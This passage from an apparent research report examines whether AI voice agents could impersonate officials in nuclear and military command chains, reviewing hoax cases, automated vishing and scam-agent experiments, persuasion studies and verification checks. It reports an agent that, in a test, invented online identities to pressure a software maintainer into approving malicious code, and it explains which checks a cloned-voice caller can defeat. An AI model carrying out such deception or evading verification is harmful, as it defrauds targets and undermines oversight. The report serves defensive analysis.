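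The caller's identity is still doubtful. A year later investigators told Dawn that he was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant under sentence of death for the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and that he had made the calls from inside Hyderabad jail. He supposedly used a mobile phone with a British SIM card, which is hard to reconcile with Rehman's verified Indian number unless he disguised his own. *Omar Saeed Sheikh*, a commentary in the Pakistani magazine Newsline, treats the story with open disbelief and questions whether the call took place at all. The diplomat's confirmation and the accounts of Rice's call make it unlikely that the story was invented outright, but the claim about the jail comes from unnamed investigators.

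The alert order was genuine, so no check on it would have caught the error. The false voice had misled Zardari earlier, when he was judging what India meant to do. None of these accounts describes a step towards using nuclear weapons. But both countries had them, and the other side can see when an air force is on its highest alert.

### A drill call in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 a telephone call led the state of Hawaii to warn its whole population of an incoming missile. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, which makes the case unusually well documented. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, gives the sequence as staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, reconstructed it:

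1. At 8:05 a.m. the night supervisor at the state's emergency management agency rang the day shift to start an unannounced drill. The supervisor pretended to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile.
2. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between it included a line from the script for a real attack: "this is not a drill".
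3. Three warning officers heard it over a speakerphone. Two understood that it was an exercise. The third, who sat at the alert terminal, later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise".
4. At 8:07 he chose the live alert from a menu. The software asked if he was sure, and he clicked "yes".

A minute later his own mobile phone sounded the alarm, which was how the staff in the room learned that the alert had gone out. The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, and at 8:12 staff stopped the system from sending it to more phones. The agency had no correction ready. It posted one on social media at 8:20, but one did not reach phones and televisions until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

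*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, the state's inquiry by Oliveira (2018), reports that the officer sent the alert even though he did not recognise the caller's voice. He acted on what the caller claimed to be and what the message contained, so a voice clone would have added nothing. The procedure in force had no step for confirming such a call before alerting the public.

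The system also didn't require a second person's approval, and the software asked only the officer who had made the mistake to confirm the alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that this officer was the only one under the wrong impression, so a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert. That holds for this drill, but all three officers were listening to the same speakerphone, and the other two knew better only because the recording included the word "exercise". If an impostor had left that word out, all three might have believed him, and a second officer would then have made the same error as the first.

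It is unclear what the man believed. He refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley cautioned that FCC staff could not rule out that he knew it was a drill and chose the wrong menu item by accident. The final report, as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018), accepts that he thought the threat was real. Oliveira records that colleagues had worried about him for over ten years, and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. He is therefore a poor guide to how a typical officer would react, though a hostile caller who can keep trying could eventually reach someone like him.

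Hawaii kept the procedure short because it would have little time to warn people. The state expected to have only 12 to 15 minutes after hearing from Pacific Command, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Spending a few of those minutes on confirmation seemed worse than risking a false alarm. After the panic, the agency required two people to approve every alert and every test.

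The aftermath also exposed a weakness in the obvious way to check an alarming message, calling a known number, which is least dependable when everybody is trying to call. So many members of the public phoned the agency that its staff couldn't cope, and some calls failed to get through. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) notes that agency employees had access to a government service that gives emergency calls priority, but none reported using it.

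The alarm spread to the public but not to the military. Pacific Command already knew there was no missile, because the drill had imitated a warning from Pacific Command itself.

### A surrender order that failed

The clearest failed attempt is a deepfake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 on 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reproduces a statement in which the station said the hackers also ran the message across the bottom of its broadcast.

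The deepfake was poorly made, with a head that sat badly on a motionless body and a voice that didn't match other recordings of Zelensky, according to Tech Policy Press' *Purported Deepfake of Ukrainian President Zelensky Aired on Television Station Website* (2022). Ukrainians had also been warned. The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering* notes that their government had told them on 2 March to expect a fake announcement of surrender. On the day the fake appeared, the defence ministry posted a video in which Zelensky said that Ukraine would not lay down its weapons. Facebook's parent company, Meta, removed the fake. There is no public report of a unit surrendering because of it.

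John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the fake failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply quickly. He warned against assuming that later fakes would be so badly made. But soldiers expect an order to surrender to come from their own commanders, so even a flawless video on a television website would not have come through the channel they expected. Because the hackers broadcast the video publicly, Zelensky also heard about it almost at once. He would not have had the same chance to respond if they had privately called one isolated commander, or if he had been out of contact on the day of the broadcast.

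### How much would a better voice have changed?

In the cases with the largest effects, it hardly mattered whether the voice resembled a particular person's. The Hawaii officer acted on a voice he didn't know, and Corona's speakers had to sound like German controllers but seldom like a specific one. Impostors who did sound right, such as the false Kuleba and the false Wiles, gave themselves away by what they asked. Better cloning would therefore have changed few of these outcomes, but several might have changed if the impostors had been better prepared and more patient, as an AI agent plausibly could be.

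The actions that followed were also ones that institutions deliberately make easy. Senators are supposed to talk to foreign ministers, air forces go on alert when a neighbour seems about to attack, and warning centres are built to warn quickly. In each case, the institution had reasonably chosen to risk occasionally responding to a false message rather than miss a real one, but a launch procedure can tolerate far fewer false orders.

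None of these impostors had to supply an authenticator. The only checks any of them faced were a number on a display, a familiar manner, a plausible story or an operator's questions. Their successes are good evidence that a false voice can frighten a president or set off an alarm, and they are directly relevant to the people who feed information to a leader. We can infer very little from them about whether a false voice could deceive a crew that checks a coded message, because no impostor here faced that test. There is no public case of anyone passing a coded nuclear launch check by voice. Governments would hide a near miss if they could, so the lack of public cases is limited evidence that none has occurred, but they could hardly have hidden a launch.

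## Can an AI agent carry out a deceptive call by itself?

In the known frauds and hoaxes, people chose the targets and usually did the talking. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether software can do the talking too. It can sustain a deceptive conversation for two or three minutes, and in one experiment about half of the people who answered its calls revealed information they should have kept secret. But those people were volunteers playing an office worker, and other experiments used even easier targets, such as a researcher who pretended to be gullible.

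### How a voice agent holds a conversation

A team at the University of Lisbon built an automated caller named ViKing to find out whether software could run a whole vishing call. As Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, describe it, ViKing repeated three steps until somebody hung up:

1. Speech-recognition software turned the other person's words into text.
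2. A language model read the conversation so far, along with a description of the character it was playing and what that character wanted, and wrote a reply.
3. Speech-synthesis software read the reply aloud.

The language model made all the choices a human con artist would make, without any researcher having to listen in. It decided how to answer an objection, when to stop pressing and when to end the call.

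ViKing had more trouble with timing than with finding something to say. People in conversation usually leave well under a second between turns, and each of the three steps takes time. ViKing's average delay was 2.1 seconds or less in three-quarters of the calls, and the line was silent during each delay. The software also had to estimate when the other person had finished speaking. Waiting longer to make sure lengthens the silence, but replying sooner risks interrupting. ViKing had both problems. One participant complained that it treated any lull as its turn to speak, even while the person at the other end was looking something up.

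ViKing did worst when people spelled out a password or a long number. They paused unevenly between characters, so ViKing mistook a pause for the end of the answer, interrupted and had to ask again. This happened in only 45 of 720 calls, but attempts to get a password failed more often in those calls.

Newer models that work directly with audio avoid some of the delay and can respond to tone as well as words. ViKing's lag and interruptions are therefore a poor guide to how an automated caller sounds in 2026. ViKing succeeded at getting information despite those faults, so its results are better treated as a minimum for what newer systems could achieve.

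### Three calls to a secretary

Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each volunteer had a sheet of facts about the company. Some were public, such as its address. The sensitive ones were the direct phone numbers of senior staff and the secretary's password and social security number.

The volunteer's real phone then rang three times. Two callers wanted harmless information, such as an address for a delivery. The other caller, who could be first, second or third, posed as a partner company's chief executive, an IT support specialist or someone from human resources, and tried to get one of the sensitive items. ViKing made all three calls, but the volunteers didn't know they were talking to software.

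The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

| What the researchers told the group | Volunteers who gave the information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Also, don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| Also, examples of what counts as sensitive | 23 of 60 | 38% |
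| Also, callers have deceived this company before, and staff must protect its information | 20 of 60 | 33% |

The totals for the first and last groups are published, and those for the middle two are calculated from the paper's list of failed calls. Overall, 124 volunteers (52%) gave the information away. Warnings cut the rate by more than half, and the specific examples seem to have helped more than the news of earlier attacks. The final drop, from 23 people to 20, could easily be chance.

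Of the 80 volunteers asked for the chief executive's direct number, 49 gave it. Half of the volunteers asked for the social security number gave it, and 35 of 80 gave the password when asked.

About a quarter of all the volunteers refused. Another 48 instead offered to transfer the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and ViKing hung up. They had improvised a rough out-of-band check, which would have moved the request to a channel that the company controlled.

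ViKing could also improvise. When volunteers asked for its surname, email address or phone number, it made up reasonable-sounding answers. This failed when the volunteer could check the answer. One asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name. ViKing invented a name and a history of meetings with him, and the volunteer ended the call. In another call, it introduced itself with the name of the person it was calling.

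After the calls, the researchers told the volunteers that the callers were software and asked when they had realised. About 82% (197 people) said they had known immediately or after a few exchanges, though hindsight probably inflates that figure. Since 124 people gave information away, at least 81 of them must also have said they noticed early. Some may have noticed only in a later call, after they had already given the information away. Others may not have found a machine's voice suspicious, since many honest businesses use automated calls.

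It is hard to say whether real employees would have done better. The volunteers were guarding fictional secrets and lost nothing by being helpful. A real secretary could lose a job by giving out a password, but could also get into trouble for being rude to a genuine chief executive. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying their percentages directly to the real world. A serious impostor might also have more information about the targets than ViKing, which had only their names, and might clone the voice of someone they knew instead of using a ready-made one.

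The researchers put the cost of an attempt at about 39 US cents, or between $0.50 and $1.16 per success depending on the warning.

### Acting on what the victim says

A caller who wants money usually has to use the victim's information while the victim is still on the line. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested only this step. The researchers gave a voice agent a web browser and had it attempt five common scams, five times each, on real websites. One researcher played a credulous victim who eventually gave the agent whatever it asked for.

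The agent completed 9 of the 25 attempts, or 36%. It did best at getting into an email account, with three successes in five, and managed a bank transfer only once. That transfer took 26 separate actions and about three minutes. When several of the actions failed, the agent retried them while keeping up the conversation. Many of the failures in other scams occurred because the agent misheard a username or password, a weakness ViKing shared.

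Fang and colleagues say they did not test persuasion, so their 36% doesn't measure how many people would fall for the call. ViKing, by contrast, persuaded people to talk but did nothing with what they told it. None of the experiments described here had an agent call unsuspecting people, persuade them to talk and then act on what they said.

*ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) examined how an agent plans a longer deception. The agent split its goal into smaller ones so that it could establish an identity and gain some trust before asking for anything. It remembered earlier answers and changed its approach when it met resistance. The conversations took place entirely in text, and the "victims" were simple scripted programs that behaved like a compliant, a sceptical or a cautious person.

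Badhe ran five kinds of scam on three language models and counted a full success when the agent completed all four planned stages without refusing or losing track of the conversation. The average success rates were 69% for Llama 3 70B, 60% for GPT-4 and 49% for Claude 3.7. All three did worst when posing as a government or police official. The tests had no human targets, so these rates measure whether a model can stay in character, not whether it can deceive someone. The figures also don't fit the stated design of 20 runs of each scam on each model. The rate for each scam on each model should be a multiple of 5%, but the published results include 59% and 43%.

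Five human raters then compared 50 of the agent's transcripts with 50 from real scam calls, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the agent scored slightly lower than the real callers for both plausibility (3.4 against 3.6) and persuasiveness (3.6 against 3.9). But the raters were only reading transcripts, so they didn't hear the voice or the delays, and they weren't under any pressure to comply.

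### Can people hear that a voice is artificial?

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 recordings to 22 adults in the United States. Each lasted 10 to 15 seconds and imitated the opening of a scam call, such as a warning about a bank account. A person read the scripts in half of the recordings and a synthetic voice read the same scripts in the other half, both in calm and urgent versions.

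The listeners labelled 37.5% of the recordings correctly. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, but they counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which lowered scores more than guessing would have on average. A better measure is sensitivity, which shows how well listeners can tell two things apart, regardless of any tendency to favour one answer. Sensitivity was close to zero, so as a group these listeners could not hear the difference.

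Many listeners took an "um", a pause or an audible breath as proof of a human speaker. That used to be reasonable, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Six of the eight synthetic recordings got more votes for "human" than for "AI". Five of the eight human recordings got more votes for "AI", often because the speaker sounded flat or too polished. The human speakers were reading from a script, which may have made them sound less natural than they would on a real call.

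Security training didn't help much. The nine listeners who had taken part in an awareness programme got an average of 9.6 recordings wrong out of 16, compared with 10 for the whole group. Many listeners were also confident in their wrong answers.

This was a small study, with two human speakers and two synthetic voices, all American and male. The synthetic voices were generic, so the results don't show whether people could spot a clone of someone they know well. A colleague might notice a wrong turn of phrase that a stranger would miss. The recordings were also too short to include any conversation, whereas ViKing's volunteers heard slow replies and interruptions, and most of them said they had noticed something. The two experiments suggest that how a caller takes part in a conversation is a stronger clue than the sound of the voice, though it becomes weaker as the delays shrink.

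Mistaking a human voice for a synthetic one matters as much for a launch chain as the opposite mistake. A duty officer who hung up on everyone who sounded artificial would sometimes hang up on a real commander, particularly one who was tired, reading from a card or speaking over a poor line. An officer's own impression is weak evidence that a voice is either real or synthetic, whether or not detection software can do better.

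### When software answers the phone

Companies also use voice agents to answer calls, so an automated caller may have to get past another AI. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) set up agents as the staff of a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company. A second AI called them in a synthetic voice and tried to get past the identity check or otherwise misuse the service. The researchers tested seven models in the answering role and limited each call to ten exchanges.

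When the answering agent could read customer records directly, the AI caller got past the identity check in 9% to 18% of attempts, depending on which of seven models the answering agent used. Three people who tried the same thing succeeded in 14% to 22% of attempts. They did better than the AI caller against every model, by about four percentage points on average. Li and colleagues attribute this to people being better at improvising when asked an identity question. But three people are too few to represent human callers in general, and three others might have done worse than the AI caller.

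The design of the check mattered far more than who was calling. In another version, the answering agent couldn't see the records and could only query the database for results. The AI caller's success rate at passing the identity check then fell to zero against every model. An agent that can't see the right answer can't reveal it, and presumably can't choose to accept one that is nearly right.

The change did not stop other kinds of abuse. Callers with valid credentials who tried to get more than they were entitled to, such as a credit limit above what the bank's policy allowed, still succeeded in 3% to 15% of attempts, because the agent identified them correctly but misjudged what they were authorized to do.

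Li and colleagues tried five caller personas: an impatient customer, a friendly manipulator, a technical expert, a confused elderly person and a supposed insider. Success rates differed by a few percentage points at most, which the researchers attribute to the strict rules they had given the answering agents. A caller's manner may sway people more than it sways software, so this result applies mainly to organisations that let an AI answer the phone.

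### Is an AI more persuasive than a person?

A separate and much larger set of experiments tests how well AI persuades people, mostly on political opinions and in text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has contributed to some of the largest. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises three experiments with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. These large experiments do not establish whether an AI can persuade better than people who are skilled at it.

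*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI and people persuade others in text chats. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a person or an AI, and then rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

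The human persuaders came from three groups:

- **Ordinary volunteers** moved opinions by 4.7 points.
- **The best performers in a persuasion tournament**, roughly the top tenth of more than 1,100 entrants, managed 7.2 points.
- **Elite competitive debaters**, who included four world champions, managed 8.3 points.

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had researched them for about eight hours on average and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

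The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI and showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier chats. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, though this could have been chance, and they still trailed the AI by about four points.

The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held its replies to a similar length and speed. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. Its advantage seems to have come largely from how much information it could give someone in a short time.

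A telephone call takes away much of that advantage. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes roughly two minutes to say, and few people would listen to it without interrupting. ViKing's volunteers complained that its answers were too long. The phone also helps human persuaders, because people talk much faster than they type. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, but their results suggest that an AI caller would be closer to a very good human persuader than to a superhuman one. That would still be valuable to an impostor, because few criminals can hire a champion debater and none can have one make a thousand calls at once.

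In their final experiment, again conducted in text, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Getting people to act is closer to what an impostor wants than changing their opinions, but donating to a well-known charity breaks no rule and needs nobody's approval.

An older model, Llama 3.1 405B, had no such lead over people. In *This House Debates AI*, it won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, as judged by independent raters. Newer models may be better, but the tasks also differed. The raters scored debates they took no part in, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether the AI changed the mind of the person it was talking to.

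These participants had no reason to resist persuasion, since they were discussing policies on which they were free to change their minds. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). A duty officer knows the procedure for handling an order far better than most voters know a policy, and following it doesn't depend on what the officer thinks of the caller's argument.

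An agent may also try deception that nobody asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test of an agent with some of its safety filters switched off. The agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### What carries over to trained duty officers?

None of these experiments tested military watch staff. Armed forces that run such tests would have good reasons not to publish the results. We can therefore only infer how a duty officer would fare from scam recordings, arguments about British policy and evidence about secretaries.

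The ViKing volunteers who received the most warning are probably the closest comparison to duty officers, and a third of them gave the secret away. They had prepared with a short video and a page of instructions. Duty officers rehearse what to do with an unexpected call, and they work among colleagues who would notice something odd. I expect the officers to do considerably better, though these studies don't measure by how much.

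Training only helps if the procedure includes the right step, and the one Hawaii's warning officers had didn't tell them to confirm the call. Some military habits could even help an impostor. Duty staff are used to acting quickly on instructions from senior people they have never met, and an officer who stalls a general risks much more than a secretary who stalls a caller. An agent that called repeatedly, with a clone of a familiar voice and accurate background knowledge, would also be a harder test than ViKing, which called once and had only a name.

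Requiring a second person to agree reduces the chance of a successful deception more reliably than a warning does. As an illustration, if duty officers gave way as often as the best-warned volunteers, one time in three, a caller who needed any one of ten officers would succeed about 98% of the time, but a caller who needed two particular officers to both give way would succeed about 11% of the time, provided each judged the call separately. ViKing's volunteers each took the call alone, so the experiment didn't measure how much a colleague would have helped.

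The results probably apply best to people near a launch chain whose job is to help callers, such as switchboard operators, office staff and IT support. They resemble the secretaries in the ViKing study, and many of them handle information that an impostor could use. Deceiving them could help a caller sound better informed later, but it would not produce an order that the forces would accept.

The results apply least to a crew that demands a secret from the caller. ViKing's volunteers had no code to ask for and no list of approved numbers to ring back. The closest any of them came to such a check was asking for the chief executive's name. Language models readily make up answers, which helps in ordinary conversation, where a plausible surname works as well as the true one, but not when only one answer is right and the person asking can check it.

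## Which checks stop a caller with a perfect voice?

Even if an AI agent can reproduce the voice of any president, minister or general well enough to fool the person's family, it doesn't have that person's telephone, memories or codes. It also won't answer when somebody rings the person's number. A check can stop this caller only if it depends on something other than the sound of the voice, and many everyday telephone checks don't.

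### Listening

Existing voice clones are good enough to fool most listeners. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people, using two recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener wrongly answered "same" for 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices, and for 83% of pairs from a person and that person's clone.

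Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports similar accuracy in many studies, between 60% and 80%, with a low of 16% for clips that mix real and synthetic speech.

The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study didn't know the speakers, and the average clip lasted about five seconds. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people have a much firmer impression of a partner's or a friend's voice, so a clone that deceives strangers may not deceive people who know the speaker. Familiarity might protect a general who has worked with a minister for years, but it does little for a duty officer who knows the minister from television. A flawless clone would deceive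 the general too.

Practice makes people slightly better at spotting fake speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game and learned the right answer after each clip. Players got 67% right in their first five rounds and 71% once they had played more than 15, and accuracy stopped rising after about 20. Fakes from commercial services, which an impostor can easily buy, were the hardest to spot, at 61%.

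The players also correctly identified only 64% of real recordings, down from 73% among players of the same game in 2021, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech, though the real recordings came from different collections, which may explain part of the drop. An officer who did no better than these players would reject more than a third of genuine callers.

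People may notice that synthetic speech sounds different without recognizing it as synthetic. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech but rated its quality differently from that of real speech.

### Caller ID and voice biometrics

The caller's number is evidence that doesn't depend on the voice. Ordinary caller ID is easy to falsify, so telephone companies in the United States and some other countries now sign it under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where the call starts attaches a digital signature and states its level of confidence that the caller has the right to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. A caller who falsely displays a ministry's number should then not receive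 the highest confidence level.

The signature can get lost when a call crosses older equipment that doesn't use internet technology. IOActive is a security company that has tested an organisation's staff with cloned voices. Its guide *Deepfake Defense* (2025) mentions this gap and recommends treating a signed number only as a useful hint. Even a perfect signature shows only which number placed the call, so an impostor with a newly bought phone gets a valid signature for that phone's number. The person who posed as Susie Wiles seemed genuine to several people at first, although the calls didn't come from her number.

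Some banks use voice biometrics, software that identifies customers by how they sound. It turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, stores the list, and later compares it with one made from the caller's speech. Barrington and colleagues used this method to find similar speakers for their experiment. Their software reduced each voice to 192 numbers and scored the resemblance between two voices from −1 to 1. A bank would choose a threshold and accept callers who scored above it.

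A flawless clone passes this voice-matching check by definition. A stricter threshold would reject a real customer with a cold or a bad line before it rejected the clone, because the customer would match the stored sample less closely. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices are not unique imprints and that synthetic speech can pass as a particular person's. People also can't change a copied voice as they can a password. Political leaders have published hours of audio of their voices, and *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds were enough for an 85% match to the original speaker.

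### Detection software

Software can detect a clone that sounds flawless to people only if the clone leaves traces. Today's clones do, and detectors find them quite well in clean recordings. Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the listening game, and it was right 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on voices from one widely used family of models, which generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text. The researchers warn that detectors often do badly on voices from systems that are new to them. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

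Cloned voices are harder to detect over the telephone. A phone network removes the highest and lowest frequencies, then uses software called a codec to compress the rest for transmission and decompress it at the other end. This can remove the traces a detector relies on or add new ones.

Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested simple detectors on speech passed through various codecs. A detector using 36 features of the sound had an equal error rate of 9.5% when conditions matched its training and 23.5% when the codecs differed. Another used only four features, all related to the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. Its rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, mainly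 because it started out worse. These small detectors were built to find out which features survive, so the best commercial products probably do better.

*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different detector. On speech collected from the internet, its error rate rose from 8.3% for the original recordings to 25.1% when they were compressed at the lowest of four bitrates. Compression at the two highest bitrates made almost no difference. With one of the newer neural-network codecs, the error rate reached 43.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

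Compression can also make real speech look artificial. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two neural codecs at low bitrates mainly hurt a detector's ability to recognise real voices. Training on compressed examples, the obvious remedy, can teach a detector to treat the marks of compression as a sign of fakery. Both the software and the officer might then mistake a commander on a poor line for a machine.

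None of these experiments used real telephone calls. The public benchmark Podonos now has two telephone versions of its 4,524 clips, one imitating landlines and older mobile networks and the other imitating 4G and 5G. According to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting a company's detector, Podonos had not yet published results for either version.

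Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms on a command centre's telephone line because impostors are so rare. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is false and the detector is right 94.5% of the time about both real and false callers. In 10,000 calls, it would probably catch the one impostor, but it would also flag about 550 genuine callers. At an error rate of 23.5%, it would flag about 2,350 genuine callers and miss almost one impostor in four. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. IOActive recommends using detectors to prompt further checks and basing the decision on those checks.

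Adding a human listener to the detector may help less than expected. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large study in which people and software tended to fail on the same kinds of fake.

Software can also be used to detect a scam from the caller's words rather than the voice. For *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 571 Korean phone scams in which the caller posed as a prosecutor. Their best model distinguished the scams from legitimate police summonses with 98% accuracy. It also predicted what the scammer would say next in a simulated call. When the caller asked for financial information, listeners who were shown these predictions rated their suspicion at 6.3 on average, compared with 6.0 for listeners given a single warning and 5.2 for those given no help. The researchers had told everyone in advance that the caller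 might be a scammer, which a real victim wouldn't know.

A perfect voice doesn't affect this kind of detector, but the detector works only if fraudulent requests differ from genuine ones. It can catch a caller posing as a prosecutor, because real prosecutors don't ask people to move their savings. But a forged military order could contain exactly the same instructions as a real one, and there are hardly any genuine launch orders to train the detector on.

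### Calling back

A common out-of-band check is to call back on a known number. The impostor isn't on the new call, so the quality of the voice clone doesn't matter.

To defeat this check, the impostor has to control the number the recipient dials. Criminals sometimes do this with a SIM swap. An impostor could also tamper with the directory where the recipient looks up the number, so the directory needs as much protection as the telephone.

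The usual problem with calling back to verify a request is that nobody answers. A finance director can wait until the chief executive's flight lands, but a command centre may not be able to wait for a leader who is travelling or under attack. In Hawaii in 2018, telephone lines jammed because so many people tried to check the missile alert at once. Even a successful callback proves only that the person on the known number confirms the request, so the recipient must still know whether that person has the authority to make it.

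IOActive suggests sending a short code through the company's messaging system and asking the caller to read it back. The check is quicker than a callback and shows that the caller can read messages in the real person's account. It fails if the impostor has taken over that account, as criminals can through the help-desk frauds.

For the riskiest payments, IOActive recommends approval by at least two people from different departments and a delay of two to 24 hours. A launch chain can also require two approvals, but it can impose a delay only if the state has decided that its forces can survive an attack and wait.

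### Personal questions and code words

A personal question tests what a caller knows. One stopped the Ferrari impostor because the answer was recent, private and unpublished. Most biographical facts about a senior official are none of these, and an AI agent could search interviews, memoirs and stolen records for them during the call. Assistants, relatives and old colleagues know many of the rest. Some questions also have so few plausible answers that guessing works. A caller asked to name the city where a meeting took place may have only five realistic choices. A genuine caller under stress may also forget the answer. IOActive advises companies not to let administrators or people who approve payments recover their accounts by answering such questions.

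If a group agrees on a code word in advance, an impostor cannot find it by researching the person they are imitating, because the word has no connection with that person's life. But anyone who overhears the word can use it until the group changes it, so IOActive recommends codes that work only once.

Challenge and response lets people reuse a secret without saying it aloud. The recipient picks an unpredictable value and reads it to the caller. The caller finds the matching reply with a shared table or a device, and the recipient checks it against the expected one. A recording of yesterday's call is useless because today's challenge is different. An eavesdropper learns one pair of values from a table that should hold far more pairs than the parties will ever need.

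A one-time authenticator is a secret value that both sides receive in advance and discard after one use. The recipient compares the value attached to the order with a stored copy. Unlike challenge and response, this needs no conversation, so it suits forces that can receive a message but can't safely answer. The US president's code card and the sealed authenticators that launch crews hold both rely on secrets distributed beforehand.

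All these checks have a cost for genuine callers too, which is the "always" side of the "always/never" problem.

| Check | What a caller with a perfect voice still needs | How a genuine caller can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Listening | Nothing | The caller sounds tired or unnatural |
| Voice biometrics | Nothing | A cold or a bad line lowers the score |
| Signed caller ID | A trusted number, or a good excuse for using another | Older equipment drops the signature |
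| Detection software | A clone whose traces don't survive the call | Compression makes the voice look artificial |
| Callback | Control of the number the recipient rings | The caller can't be reached |
| Personal question | Research or a lucky guess | The caller forgets the answer |
| Fixed code word | To have learned the word once | The caller forgets it or uses an old one |
| Challenge and response | The secret, or live contact with someone who has it | The caller has lost the table or device |
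| One-time authenticator | The unused secret value | The two sides hold different values |

### How well can a code resist a forger?

The mathematics of authentication codes gives exact limits on what a forger can do without the secret key. *Codes Which Detect Deception* (Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane, 1974) describes an early version of the problem, in which a casino manager under-reports the slot machines' takings and keeps the difference. The owner installs a device in each machine that encrypts the day's takings with a secret key and punches the result onto paper tape, which the manager posts to the owner. The manager knows how the device works and can alter the tape, but doesn't know the key. The owner wants a code that makes an altered tape very unlikely to look valid.

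Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, developed a general theory at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In his model a sender wants to tell a recipient which of S possible orders applies. They share a secret key, which determines the message that stands for each order. There are M possible messages, and the recipient rejects any that the key doesn't allow. The opponent knows everything about the system except the key, and has two ways to attack:

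- In **impersonation**, the opponent sends a false message before the real sender has sent anything.
- In **substitution**, the opponent intercepts a genuine message and replaces it with one that conveys a different order.

The first limit is that an opponent who picks one of the M possible messages at random has at least an S/M chance of having it accepted. Whatever the key, the recipient must accept at least S messages, because each of the S orders needs at least one of its own. If M equalled S, the recipient would accept everything. The designer's only defence is to make M much larger than S, so that nearly all possible messages are invalid.

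The other limit concerns the number of keys, K. If they are all equally likely, the opponent's best attack succeeds with a probability of at least 1/√K, provided there are at least two possible orders. Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane found this bound under slightly narrower conditions, and Simmons proved it more generally. Johansson, in *Authentication codes*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, gives a short derivation:

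1. A genuine message has to depend on the key, or the recipient couldn't tell it from a forgery. Anyone who sees the message therefore learns something about the key. Call the average amount *I* bits.
2. The less a message depends on the key, the easier it is to invent one. Impersonation succeeds with a probability of at least 2^−*I*.
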